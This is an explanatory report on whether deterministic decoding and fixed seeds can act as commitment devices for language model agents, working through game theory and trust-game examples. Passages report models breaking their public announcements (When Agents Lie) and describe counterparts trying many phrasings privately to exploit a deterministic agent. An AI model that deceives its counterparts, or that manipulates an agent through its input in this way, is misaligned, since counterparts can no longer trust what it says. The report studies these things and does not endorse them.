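# Deterministic decoding and fixed seeds as commitment devices for AI agents

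## How a language model agent chooses its words, and what a commitment is

A language model agent is software in which a large language model plans, calls tools, reads the results and takes further actions for whoever deployed it. These agents fix software, handle refund requests and run data analyses. Some of their work involves dealing with a counterpart, such as a customer, a supplier or another company's agent. The counterpart chooses its actions based on what it expects the agent to do. It cannot know exactly what the agent will do, because the agent normally draws its words at random from probabilities that the model computes.

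Whoever runs the model can switch off the randomness in its word choice, which makes the decoding deterministic, or fix the seed, the number that determines all the random choices. Either way, the agent's exact words become predictable in principle. Game theorists have long known that a party that can show in advance what it will do sometimes gets a better deal than one that keeps its options open. They call an arrangement that restricts a party's choices for this purpose a commitment device. Whether a decoding setting can serve as one depends partly on engineering and partly on who controls the setting. The provider runs the model on its hardware and controls the decoding, while the operator deploys the agent, writes its instructions and answers for what it does. One firm can be both.

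### Tokens, logits and temperature

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Its vocabulary is a fixed list of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. At each step, the model takes in all the text so far and computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Logits can be negative and need not add up to 1, so a formula called the softmax turns them into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each logit, then divides each result by the sum of all the results.

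*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why agents behave differently from run to run, gives the example of a customer-support agent with four possible next steps. Looking up the order has a logit of 2.5, escalating the case 1.35, asking a clarifying question 1.0 and denying the request −1.0. The softmax converts these to probabilities of 63.7, 20.2, 14.2 and 1.9 percent.

A separate procedure, the decoding rule, then uses the model's probabilities to choose one token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so this agent would look up the order every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so the agent would deny the request in about one run in fifty.

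Temperature controls how often sampling departs from the top token. The decoding rule divides every logit by the temperature before applying the softmax. In Hydari and Iqbal's example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of the order lookup to 86.9 percent, while a temperature of 2 lowers it to 45.3 percent and raises the probability of denial to 7.9 percent. As the temperature approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 100 percent. Dividing by zero is impossible, so software that accepts a temperature of zero usually switches to greedy decoding, which is why "temperature zero" and "greedy decoding" are interchangeable.

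Many systems also filter the list before drawing a token. Top-p filtering keeps the most probable tokens, adding them in order until their probabilities total at least p, and discards the rest. With p at 0.9, the support agent keeps its first three options, which together hold 98.1 percent of the probability, so it never denies the request. Top-k filtering is cruder and keeps a fixed number of tokens, the k most probable.

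### Seeds and Gumbel-max sampling

Computers normally sample using a pseudorandom generator, a deterministic algorithm whose output looks random. Its seed fixes the whole sequence of numbers it produces. Hydari and Iqbal conclude that an agent's output is a draw from a distribution before anyone sets the seed, but a deterministic function of its inputs once the seed, model, text, decoding settings and numerical environment are all fixed.

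There are several ways to get from a random number to a token. Most modern inference engines, the programs that serve models to users, rely on Gumbel-max sampling, according to Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*. The open-source engine vLLM is one of them, and vLLM's *Model Runner V2*, the announcement of its rebuilt core, lists a new routine for the method. It runs as follows:

1. Compute the logits and strike out every token that fails the top-k or top-p filter.
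2. Use the seed to generate a number u between 0 and 1 for each token, and convert it to noise by the formula g = −log(−log u). Statisticians call this Gumbel noise.
3. Multiply each token's noise by the temperature T and add it to the token's logit, giving a score of logit + T × g.
4. Take the token with the largest score.

Picking the token with the highest noisy score gives exactly the same probabilities as drawing from the softmax, as *FlashSampling* (Ruiz, Qin and colleagues, 2026) states in a theorem. The paper divides the logits by the temperature instead of multiplying the noise by it. The two versions agree because dividing every score by the same positive number doesn't change their ranking. When the noise is multiplied by a temperature of zero, it disappears, and the fourth step is greedy decoding.

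Suppose an agent has to answer an offer with one of two tokens. "Accept" has a logit of 2.0 and "decline" has 1.5, so at temperature 1 the softmax gives "accept" a 62 percent chance. Suppose also that the seed produces u-values of about 0.40 and 0.74, which convert to noise of 0.1 for "accept" and 1.2 for "decline".

| Temperature | Score of "accept" | Score of "decline" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
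| 0 (greedy) | 2.0 | 1.5 | accepts |
| 0.4 | 2.04 | 1.98 | accepts |
| 1 | 2.1 | 2.7 | declines |

With this seed and these logits, the agent declines every time it runs at temperature 1. Across many different seeds, it would accept 62 percent of the time. It declines only when the Gumbel draw for "decline" exceeds the independent draw for "accept" by more than 0.5. This happens with probability 1/(1 + e^0.5), or 38 percent, which is the probability the softmax assigns to "decline". *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) includes a proof that this match holds for any number of tokens.

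The table also shows that the seed alone does not determine the agent's choice. The choice also depends on the temperature, with the tipping point here at about 0.45, and on the logits. If the counterpart rewords the offer and the logit of "accept" rises from 2.0 to 2.7, its score at temperature 1 becomes 2.8, and the same seed now yields an acceptance. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses this separation between noise and logits to generate variants of student essays. Its method recovers noise that would have produced an existing text, changes the model's input, and runs the sampling again with the old noise. At a given temperature, a fixed seed therefore determines how the agent responds to each possible text, but not which text it will receive.

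The open-source engine SGLang already offers reproducible sampling. Its developers' announcement, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), describes a sampler that computes Gumbel noise from the seed with a fixed scrambling function. Identical inputs and seed then give identical samples, even above temperature zero, provided the logits are also identical, which they often aren't in ordinary service. SGLang's deterministic mode uses a default seed of 42, according to its documentation page *Deterministic Inference*, so an operator who doesn't choose a seed may be using one that anyone can look up.

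### From tokens to an action

An agent's reply to an offer is usually more than one token long. After choosing each token, the software appends it to the text, and the model scores the whole vocabulary again. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10^93 different sequences of twenty tokens. *Gumbel Straight Flow* (2026) describes the whole process as one deterministic mapping from a table of noise values to a finished text.

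This generation loop runs inside a second loop. Once the model finishes its text, a program parses it into an action, often a tool call, which is a structured line that names a tool and its inputs. The software runs the tool and adds the result to the agent's text, together with any new message from the counterpart, and the model starts generating again. A purchasing agent might check stock, read a supplier's email and compute a price before it writes the one sentence the supplier sees.

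Small differences between runs grow in this arrangement. In Hydari and Iqbal's support example, two runs share every token up to the name of the tool, where one selects the order lookup and the other escalates the case to a human. The runs then receive different results and continue from different texts. A database query for active accounts differs by a few tokens from one for active and pending accounts, but it returns a different set of people.

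A seed controls only the random draws. Hydari and Iqbal note that it cannot keep a web page or database row from changing. A supplier who knows the purchasing agent's model, settings and seed still cannot work out the reply without knowing what the stock check returned.

### Schelling's idea of commitment

Being predictable can help a negotiator. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) imagined a man who wants to buy a house for $16,000 although it is worth $20,000 to him. Saying that he will go no higher is useless if the seller knows what the house is worth to him. So he makes an irrevocable, enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. Buying the house for $18,000 would have left him $2,000 ahead without the bet, but now it would leave him $3,000 behind, so he would rather walk away. A seller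 who understands this, and who prefers $16,000 to no sale, accepts $16,000.

The buyer gained by making himself worse off at every price above $16,000. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960), which reprinted the essay, describes commitment more generally as visibly and irreversibly cutting some of one's own payoffs. One of the book's small games shows how this works. Column picks I or II, then Row sees the choice and picks i or ii.

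| | Column picks I | Column picks II |
|---|---|---|
| Row picks i | Row 2, Column 5 | Row 1, Column 0 |
| Row picks ii | Row 0, Column 1 | Row 5, Column 2 |

Without a commitment, Row will answer I with i and II with ii, since those moves give Row more. Column can work that out, so Column picks I and gets 5, while Row gets 2. If Row attaches a penalty of 5 to picking i before Column moves, Row will pick ii whatever Column does. Column then gets 1 from I and 2 from II, so Column picks II, and Row gets 5 without incurring the penalty.

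The commitment helps Row only if Column knows about it. If Row takes on the penalty in secret, Column still picks I, expecting i in reply. Row then faces −3 from i or 0 from ii, so it chooses ii and ends up worse off than with no commitment. Schelling called the buyer's device a needless surrender of flexibility unless the seller can see and understand it. Telling the seller may not be enough, because the seller needs evidence. Schelling remarked that one can mail a signed cheque but cannot prove over the telephone that a cheque bears a genuine signature. An agent that announces its own seed in a chat window has much the same problem, because the message doesn't prove that the agent is using that seed.

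The restriction must also be hard to escape. In the game above, the penalty has to exceed 2. With a penalty of 1, Row would still prefer i after Column picks I. Schelling also pointed out that the house seller can find the third party and pay for the buyer's release from the bet. A commitment, in the sense that matters for AI agents, is therefore a restriction on one's later choice that others can observe and that nobody can easily undo before the choice is made.

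Schelling also discussed sending a representative to bargain. If the representative's instructions are visibly difficult or impossible to change, the representative can hold a position that the principal could not hold in person. A language model agent whose operator has fixed its settings resembles such a representative, but only if the operator can't later change them unseen.

In everyday speech, a promise is a statement about what one will do. An agent that writes "we will not go above $16,000" can still offer more in its next message. Schelling used "promise" in a stronger sense, to mean a commitment to the other party that the other party can enforce or waive. His example is a corporation's legal "right" to be sued, which sounds like a burden but lets the corporation make an enforceable promise to repay a loan. The house buyer's bet has to work differently, since a seller who could cancel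 it would do so at once.

Habit is easy to mistake for commitment because both make behaviour predictable. A bank manager who has never opened the vault at night has a habit, which a robber with a gun can make him break. A time lock, one of the devices Schelling lists, removes the option. When an agent has run on greedy decoding for a year, its counterparts have good grounds to predict its behaviour, but they don't have a commitment if the provider can change the setting without anyone noticing.

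### Three candidate devices

Greedy decoding is the simplest candidate for a commitment device. A counterpart with the same model and the same text can compute what the agent will do, and in the offer example it would find that the agent accepts.

An operator can instead keep sampling and disclose a fixed seed in advance. The counterpart then adds the same noise to the same logits and learns that the agent will decline, even though acceptance was more probable.

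The remaining device is a published sampling procedure whose seed stays secret until the agent has acted. Until then, the counterpart knows only that the agent has a 62 percent chance of accepting. Afterwards, it learns the seed and can replay the run to check whether the declared model, text and seed produce the answer it received. Keeping the seed secret is useful when one side's gain is the other's loss because, as Schelling observed, the great danger in such cases is that the opponent finds out one's move.

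## From a fixed decoding rule to a commitment: the argument and its premises

Greedy decoding, a disclosed seed and a published sampling procedure all rely on the same reasoning: if an agent picks its words by a fixed rule, others can count on what it will do. No author seems to have set out the whole argument. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, come closest. They start from the observation that source code determines an AI agent's behaviour, so others can sometimes predict it by analysing the code or running a copy. Reconstructed for a language model agent, the argument has four premises:

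1. With a fixed decoding rule, the agent's output is a function of the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its input and the seed.
2. The counterpart can compute that function, or learn enough about it to predict the output.
3. Nobody can change the weights, the input, the seed or the decoding rule before the agent acts.
4. The counterpart acts on what it learns, and the agent ends up better off.

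If all four premises hold, the fixed decoding rule is a commitment device that benefits the agent. If only premise 4 fails, the agent is still committed, but it gains nothing from the commitment and may be worse off.

Hydari and Iqbal support premise 1 with a short proof by induction. Two copies of a model with the same text and the same random state compute the same probabilities, draw the same random number and pick the same token. Each copy appends that token, so the texts still match at the next step, and the same reasoning applies until the reply ends. The proof assumes that identical text always produces identical logits, which is often untrue on busy servers.

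In Hydari and Iqbal's account, "input" includes the conversation so far, retrieved documents, earlier tool results, the list of available tools and any system prompt, as well as the counterpart's message. The system prompt contains the operator's standing instructions to the agent, which the counterpart normally never sees.

### Determinism, reproducibility, predictability and commitment

Suppose a retailer runs a refund agent with greedy decoding. The agent is deterministic in the sense of premise 1, because its weights and input allow only one reply. It is also reproducible if the retailer's machines return the same reply when the same complaint is submitted twice. A deterministic agent can fail to be reproducible if rounding differences on a busy server change which of two nearly tied tokens it picks.

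Whether a deterministic agent is predictable depends on who is predicting. The retailer's engineers can run the agent on a complaint and see the reply in advance, but a customer with no access to the model can't. *Causal Determinism*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes a tendency to confuse determinism with predictability.

A customer with a perfect copy of the agent can predict today's reply, but the retailer can still install a different model overnight. The retailer has a commitment only if it can't cheaply do that and the customer can see that it can't. Formal models usually assume this. In the model of Kovařík and colleagues, the robot that one player analyses is the one the other player has actually sent. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (2026) likewise assumes that a buyer and a seller cannot override their agents at no cost once they have seen the agents'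 private information, and it treats this as the difference between an agent that executes a policy and an algorithm that only advises. *Conditional Recall* (2025) lists ways such schemes fail in practice, including code that others cannot fully inspect and code that its owner can modify after inspection.

Researchers use "commitment" in different senses. Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, defines an agent's commitment ability as its ability to give others an accurate model of its future behaviour, which is closer to what this report calls predictability. Leskelä calls ways of binding oneself, such as visibly throwing out the steering wheel in a game of chicken, commitment mechanisms. Interpretability researchers ask when a model has settled on an answer that it hasn't yet written. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) warns that greedy decoding can't show this,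 because a greedy run that is stopped halfway and resumed reaches the same ending by construction, however undecided the model was when it stopped.

Determinism doesn't make an agent do what it announces either, since an agent that breaks an announcement under greedy decoding would only break the same one every time. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had three frontier models play six repeated games in which each agent formed a private plan, announced an action publicly and then acted. In the conditions with the most deception, over 90 percent of the departures from an announcement were already in the private plan. The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break nearly all its announcements in another.

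A commitment need not be deterministic. In a Stackelberg game, the standard model of commitment, one player can commit to a probability for each of its actions, and the other player responds to those probabilities. An agent with a published sampling procedure and a secret seed could be bound in this way. Its counterpart can run what Kovařík and colleagues call mixed-strategy simulation, which reveals the probabilities of the agent's actions but not which action it will take. A counterpart who also has the seed can run pure-strategy simulation and learn the exact action.

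Different kinds of prediction need different kinds of stability. In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) distinguish outputs that match bit for bit, outputs whose frequencies stay the same across many runs, and outputs whose meaning stays the same even when the wording varies. Stable meaning is enough for a customer who wants to know whether a refund is coming, but replay requires something much closer to a bit-for-bit match.

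### Greedy decoding with secret weights

If a retailer rents a proprietary model and truthfully announces that it uses greedy decoding, its customers still can't compute the next reply because they don't have the weights. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) assumes that others can simulate an AI agent faithfully by running a copy of its computation. The retailer's customers can't do this, so they must infer the agent's policy from its behaviour. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) describes a similar situation, called partial transparency, in which a program receives a belief about the other program instead of the program itself.

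Observing a model's choices can reveal enough for an opponent to profit, even without access to the weights. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) had six models play a game in which one player earns more when both make the same choice and the other earns more when they differ, so each player gains by predicting the other's choice. Foster randomly split the replies to each prompt into two halves, used one half to work out the opponent's best response, and tested that response on the other half. Against four of the six models, this opponent earned roughly 4 to 14 percent more than it would in equilibrium, even though the models had a random number tool available.

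But that opponent had already seen replies to the same prompt it was predicting. A customer who has watched the agent answer thirty complaints knows its replies to those thirty and has to guess how it would answer others. Joshi and colleagues report that models that look perfectly reliable on standard prompts often fail when someone paraphrases or reorders the prompts.

A good guess may not be enough for a commitment. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in what the second player observes eliminates the advantage of moving first. Suppose a buyer pays in advance only if it expects the seller's agent to deliver, and it can run an imperfect test on that agent. If the buyer is certain that the seller has installed an honest agent, it will treat a bad test result as an error and pay anyway. The seller then does better by installing a dishonest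 agent. The buyer can foresee this, so its certainty was unjustified and it won't pay.

*Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* replies that Bagwell's result depends on considering only equilibria in which nobody randomises. The same game also has an equilibrium with some randomisation, and its outcome is close to that of perfect commitment when the noise is small. This is a good reason not to dismiss approximate prediction, though it relies on the players reaching that equilibrium.

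The cost of observing a commitment creates a similar difficulty. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, if the second player must pay even a little to observe the first player's move, payoffs are the same as if the move were invisible. Commitment regains its value if the players are less than fully rational. Running a copy of a large model costs money, and *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) describes simulation as a decision about whether to pay to let the other player commit. A counterpart who is already confident of the result has little reason to pay for the simulation.

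### A public seed with a secret system prompt

In the earlier offer example, the seed gave "accept" noise of 0.1 and "decline" noise of 1.2. A counterpart who knows the seed can calculate from these values that, at temperature 1, the agent will accept if the logit of "accept" exceeds that of "decline" by more than 1.1. The seed reveals only this threshold. With logits of 2.0 and 1.5, the gap is 0.5 and the agent declines. If the hidden system prompt includes an instruction to clear the agent's stock by Friday, the gap might be 3, and the agent accepts.

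The counterpart therefore knows the threshold but not which side of it the agent is on. Even a counterpart that had the model's weights would have to guess the prompt to compute the logits. The operator could publish the prompt, but it may contain the lowest price the agent will accept, and a counterpart that learned that price would have no reason to offer more.

Premise 3 is in doubt here as well. If the counterpart can't see the system prompt, it can't tell whether the operator has rewritten it. A new prompt could produce entirely different replies even with the same public seed.

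### When the counterpart writes the input

Suppose instead that everything is public and only the operator's side is frozen: the weights, system prompt, seed and decoding rule. The operator has then fixed a policy, meaning a rule that assigns an output to every possible input. The counterpart still chooses the input, because it writes the message the agent responds to.

Changes that any human reader would consider irrelevant can alter the result. Foster kept the game the same but varied the letters that stood for the two actions and the order in which the prompt listed the actions. At one setting of the prizes, Google's Gemma 4 31B, answering immediately and sampling at temperature 1, chose the action listed first in all 480 replies. An opponent who controlled the order could therefore have determined the model's choice.

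A counterpart with a copy of the agent can try a thousand phrasings of a bad offer in private, find one that the agent accepts and send only that one. With greedy decoding or a disclosed seed, the counterpart knows that the phrasing will work, whereas if the agent used a fresh secret seed, it could only improve the counterpart's odds. Joshi and colleagues make the same point about safety, arguing that determinism lets an attacker repeat an exploit reliably after finding it once.

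One remedy is to restrict what the counterpart can write, because no one can list the agent's response to every possible message in a free text box. If the counterpart can submit only a form with a whole-dollar price from $15,000 to $20,000, there are 5,001 possible inputs, and both sides can run all of them in advance. The agent's policy is then a list of prices it accepts and prices it refuses, which works as a conditional commitment.

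Conditional policies can be valuable when they respond to the right thing. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies programs that read each other's source code before choosing to cooperate or defect (serve themselves at the other's expense). One of these programs cooperates only if it finds a mathematical proof, within a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it. No code the other side submits can exploit this program, because rewording the code doesn't create a valid proof. A language model has no such proof check, so the text it reads affects its logits directly.

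### An agent that always defects

The simplest programs in Critch and colleagues' paper ignore their input. CooperateBot always cooperates and DefectBot always defects. DefectBot is completely predictable because its code is a single instruction that anyone can read, and rewording a message to it doesn't change what it does. If its owner also can't replace it, premises 1 to 3 all hold.

Premise 4 fails whenever the counterpart uses what it has read. A program that cooperates only on proof of cooperation finds no such proof about DefectBot, so it defects too. DefectBot does better against CooperateBot, which never reads the code, and against programs whose search for proofs is too limited. Critch and colleagues describe a program that cooperates unless it can prove that the other side will defect. It defects against DefectBot if its proofs can run to a billion characters, but if they can run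 to only ten, it finds no proof and cooperates, and DefectBot exploits it.

So DefectBot gains only from counterparts that don't understand it, whereas a commitment should benefit an agent when its counterparts do understand it. An operator who switches a badly behaved agent to greedy decoding therefore gives its counterparts more reason to avoid it. Full transparency doesn't automatically drive out agents like DefectBot, however. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* includes a theorem that any stable pair of fixed actions in the original game stays stable when players submit readable programs that always take those actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so mutual defection is stable, and so is a pair of DefectBots.

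### How greedy decoding can misstate an agent's leaning

When a reply is longer than one token, greedy decoding can produce something very different from the agent's normal behaviour with the noise removed. Suppose an agent's reply to an offer begins with "I" (probability 0.40), "We" (0.35) or "Sorry" (0.25). It accepts with probability 0.9 after "I" and always declines after "We" or "Sorry".

| First token | What follows | Probability of the whole reply |
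|---|---|---|
| "I" | accepts | 0.40 × 0.9 = 0.36 |
| "I" | declines | 0.40 × 0.1 = 0.04 |
| "We" | declines | 0.35 |
| "Sorry" | declines | 0.25 |

Greedy decoding always picks "I" and then acceptance. Under sampling, the agent declines 64 percent of the time, because the three ways of declining are together more probable than the one way of accepting. If an operator tested this agent with sampling, saw it decline most such offers, and then switched to greedy decoding for predictability, the agent would accept them all.

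Acceptance is the most probable single reply in this example, but it needn't be. If the chance of acceptance after "I" were 0.6, greedy decoding would still produce an acceptance every time, although that reply would have a probability of only 0.24, lower than either "We" followed by a refusal or "Sorry" followed by a refusal. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) calls greedy decoding myopic because taking the best token at each step doesn't always produce the most probable text. In the paper's example, a model's top word has a probability of 0.45 at every step, so sampling ten words would reproduce the greedy text only about once in 2,900 attempts.

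Small changes in the input also have much larger effects under greedy decoding. Suppose the counterpart's rewording raises the logit of "We" by 0.14 and leaves the other logits unchanged. "We" now has a probability of 38.2 percent and "I" has 38.0 percent, so greedy decoding switches from always accepting to always declining. Under sampling, the chance of acceptance falls only from 36 percent to 34 percent.

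Fixing a seed while keeping temperature 1 doesn't show which way the agent leans either. It selects one row of the table, and 64 percent of seeds would select a refusal. Finding the agent's leaning requires adding up the probabilities of all the replies that amount to the same action, or estimating the total from many samples. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* takes the first approach with questions that have only a few possible answers, and measures each answer's probability at points before the model states one.

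Greedy decoding can still serve as a commitment to accept. A commitment is often useful because it makes an agent do something it otherwise wouldn't. But the greedy reply is not evidence of what the agent would do under a different decoding rule or after a slightly different message.

### Whether sampling noise matters in practice

An agent's choices may be so stable that the decoding rule hardly affects them. If an agent has a 99.9 percent chance of refusing a bad offer, it will refuse under greedy decoding and under almost any seed, so fixing the settings adds very little.

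There is good evidence for this view. In Foster's experiment, Gemma 4 sampled at temperature 1 with reasoning switched on. In 65 of 72 versions of the prompt with unequal prizes, it chose the same action in all 40 replies. It often worked out that it should randomise, then reasoned its way to a single option anyway. When Foster told it to choose between two letters with unequal probabilities, it picked the letter with the higher probability in all 3,840 replies. *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025) repeated auction and stock-ordering tasks three times per setting and found correlations above 0.99 between runs. Reserve prices and profits also stayed consistent at temperatures from 0 to 1.

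Such stability helps a counterpart predict, but it is a habit, and the operator can end it by changing the prompt. It also doesn't extend to every choice. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four fairly small models, with between 7 and 12 billion parameters, using four temperatures and five seeds. Depending on the model, 72 to 82 percent of the requests got the same decision all 20 times, whether that was to refuse, comply or comply in part. The rest changed at least once. Changing only the seed gave these results:

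| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

The figures are the percentages of requests whose decision differed between seeds. Seeds have no effect at temperature zero, so Larsen attributes the changes in that row to numerical differences between runs and to inconsistency in the AI judge that labelled the replies.

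The changes were concentrated in borderline requests. Larsen rated a request unstable if the most common decision occurred in fewer than 16 of its 20 runs. 89 percent of copyright requests were unstable, compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm. In one copyright case, a model refused ten times, complied in part seven times and complied fully three times. For that request, the model's disposition doesn't determine whether it complies, but fixing the seed does.

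Negotiation tends to produce borderline cases. A supplier that can keep revising its offer has an incentive to move toward the worst price the purchasing agent would still accept, and near that price the agent's reasons for accepting and declining are almost equally strong. If the agent's probabilities of accepting and declining are also nearly equal, the seed or the choice of greedy decoding determines whether it accepts, and therefore which side gets the better terms.

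A model with equally good reasons for two actions may still be more likely to choose one of them. Foster included a version of the game in which neither action had an advantage. With reasoning on, Gemma 4 chose the first action listed in all 1,440 replies. Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash each did so in at least 348 of 360. When one of these models faces such a choice, its counterpart would gain more from deciding which option to list first than from learning the seed.

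## When it pays an agent to be predictable

Whether an agent gains when others can predict it, as premise 4 of the argument holds, depends on the game and on how much its counterpart learns. In the same game, the agent's operator can make a good profit if the counterpart knows only how likely each action is, but lose much of that profit if the counterpart knows exactly which action is coming.

We assume for now that the counterpart, Alice, sees whatever the operator, Bob, has committed his agent to, at no cost and without error, and that Bob can't change it afterwards. This keeps the question separate from the doubts about premises 1 to 3.

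### Four outcomes of one trust game

Alice is deciding whether to pay Bob's agent in advance for some goods. The agent can cooperate by delivering them or defect by keeping the money.

| | Agent cooperates | Agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts | Alice 1, Bob 1 | Alice −2, Bob 2 |
| Alice walks away | Alice 0, Bob 0 | Alice 0, Bob 0 |

If the agent cooperates with probability p, trusting it gives Alice an average of p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2. This is at least 0 when p is at least 2/3, so Alice trusts the agent if she believes it is at least that likely to cooperate.

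Without commitment, Bob gets 0. Once Alice has paid, he would earn 2 by defecting and only 1 by cooperating, so he would set the agent to defect. Alice expects this and doesn't pay.

Suppose Bob commits to greedy decoding, and the greedy reply to Alice's order is to cooperate. Alice knows that trusting will give her 1, so she trusts, and Bob also gets 1.

Bob could instead publish a sampling procedure that makes the agent cooperate 70 percent of the time, and hide the draw until Alice has decided. Trusting is now worth 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.1 to Alice, which is still better than walking away. Bob gets 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.3 on average. He does better than with greedy decoding because Alice will accept some defection as long as she comes out ahead on average.

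If Bob publishes the seed too, Alice can work out the draw before she decides. She trusts the agent when the seed leads to cooperation and walks away when it leads to defection. Bob gets 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, and Alice's average rises from 0.1 to 0.7. Publishing the seed has moved 0.6 from Bob to Alice. (This assumes that Bob doesn't choose the seed. If he did, he would pick one that makes the agent cooperate and get 1, the same as with greedy decoding.)

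### Knowing the probabilities and knowing the draw

Game theorists call a single definite action a pure strategy, and a set of probabilities over actions a mixed strategy. Mixed-strategy simulation reveals the agent's mixed strategy, and pure-strategy simulation reveals the action it will draw. In the formal definitions by Kovařík and colleagues, Alice pays a cost c for either one and then chooses her best reply to what she has learned. Write a for Alice's action, s for the agent's draw, u for Alice's payoff and E for the average over draws. Her payoffs are then:

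- mixed-strategy simulation: max over a of E[u(a, s)], minus c
- pure-strategy simulation: E[max over a of u(a, s)], minus c

The first is the highest average payoff that any single choice gives across the possible draws. The second is found by taking the highest payoff available for each draw and averaging those. For the 70 percent agent, ignoring the cost, they are 0.1 and 0.7. The second can never be lower than the first, since someone who knows the draw can ignore it. The definitions also assume that Alice breaks ties in Bob's favour.

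The paper's clearest example is rock-paper-scissors. Suppose Bob sends a robot that picks each move with probability 1/3 using its own random number generator. Alice can win every time with pure-strategy simulation, but with mixed-strategy simulation she learns only that the three moves are equally likely, which doesn't help her. If Bob instead owns three robots that each play a single move, and he picks one of them at random, Alice can learn the move from either kind of simulation.

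An operator who wants an unpredictable agent must put the randomness inside the agent. If the operator instead rolls a die each morning to choose among three system prompts and runs the chosen one with greedy decoding, a counterpart who can simulate that day's agent can still predict its actions.

### What a leader gains by committing to probabilities

In a Stackelberg game, the leader commits to a strategy and the follower responds. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) gives an example in which the leader gets a payoff of 1 without a commitment, 2 by committing to one action and almost 2.5 by committing to a probability for each action. The equivalent payoffs for Bob are 0, 1 and 4/3.

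The 4/3 comes from a general method that Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm published in 2006. For each of the follower's actions, the leader finds the probabilities that maximise the leader's payoff while keeping that action the follower's best reply, then chooses the best of the results. To get Alice to trust him, Bob maximises p + 2(1 − p) while keeping 3p − 2 at least 0. His payoff falls as p rises, so he sets p at 2/3 and gets 4/3. If Alice walks away, he gets 0 whatever he does. His best commitment is therefore to cooperate two-thirds of the time. Each maximisation is a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly even when there are many actions.

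Conitzer also explains why disclosing a random seed does so much worse. If a leader picks at random which action to commit to, the follower sees the pick before acting, so the leader has not committed to a mixed strategy. The leader's average payoff is then an average of the payoffs from committing to single actions, and it can't exceed the best of them. Bob's 0.7 therefore could not have exceeded the 1 he gets from always cooperating.

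Under certain conditions, committing to the right probabilities never hurts the leader. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010) proved in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* that the leader's equilibrium payoffs, taken as a set, are at least as high as its Nash equilibrium payoffs when both players move at the same time. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply to the other's. Conitzer's intuition is that the leader could always commit to its Nash equilibrium probabilities, and the follower's equilibrium response would still be a best reply.

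The guarantee holds only if the follower sees the leader's probabilities but not the action drawn from them. The leader must also be free to choose the best probabilities. If the follower is indifferent between actions, it must either choose the one the leader prefers or respond to a small change in the probabilities that breaks the tie. The guarantee does not cover commitment to a single action. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a leader who commits to rock loses to a follower who plays paper.

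In a two-player game, Bob can't improve his result further by giving Alice a hint about the draw. *Commitment to Correlated Strategies* (Conitzer and Korzhyk, 2011) studies leaders who draw an action and then send followers signals that can depend on it. With one follower, there is always an optimal scheme that sends the same signal every time, which conveys no information. With three or more players, signals that depend on the draw can help the leader, so an agent that deals with several counterparts at once might have a reason to reveal something about its draw.

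### Why 70 percent and not two-thirds

At exactly 2/3, trusting and walking away are both worth 0 to Alice. In the theory, she trusts Bob when the two are equal, but she could equally walk away, which would leave Bob with 0 instead of 4/3.

When a leader's best commitment is a mixture of actions, the follower nearly always has another reply that is equally good for the follower but worse for the leader. *Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) considers games with payoffs drawn at random from a continuous distribution. With probability 1, the leader in such a game has only one best commitment, which is either a single action with one best reply or a mixture with this weakness. The leader's loss from the other reply is usually not negligible.

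Bob can fix this by cooperating more often than the minimum needed for Alice to trust him. If he cooperates 70 percent of the time, Alice has a definite reason to trust him, and his payoff is only about 0.03 below the theoretical best. The right margin depends on how accurately Alice can observe the probability. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) finds that the commitment that would be best if the follower knew it exactly is far from optimal when the follower has to learn it from a limited number of observations.

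This can matter a lot in the trust game. Suppose Alice has seen 20 independent runs of the agent and trusts it if it cooperated in at least two-thirds of them (14 or more).

| Agent's true cooperation rate | Chance that Alice trusts it | Bob's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 61% | 0.79 |
| 80% | 91% | 1.10 |
| 85% | 98% | 1.12 |
| 90% | 99.8% | 1.10 |
| 100% | 100% | 1.00 |

The 70 percent agent now earns Bob less than plain cooperation does, because an unlucky sample leads Alice to walk away in almost two cases out of five. Bob does best at around 85 percent, where his advantage over always cooperating has shrunk to about 0.12.

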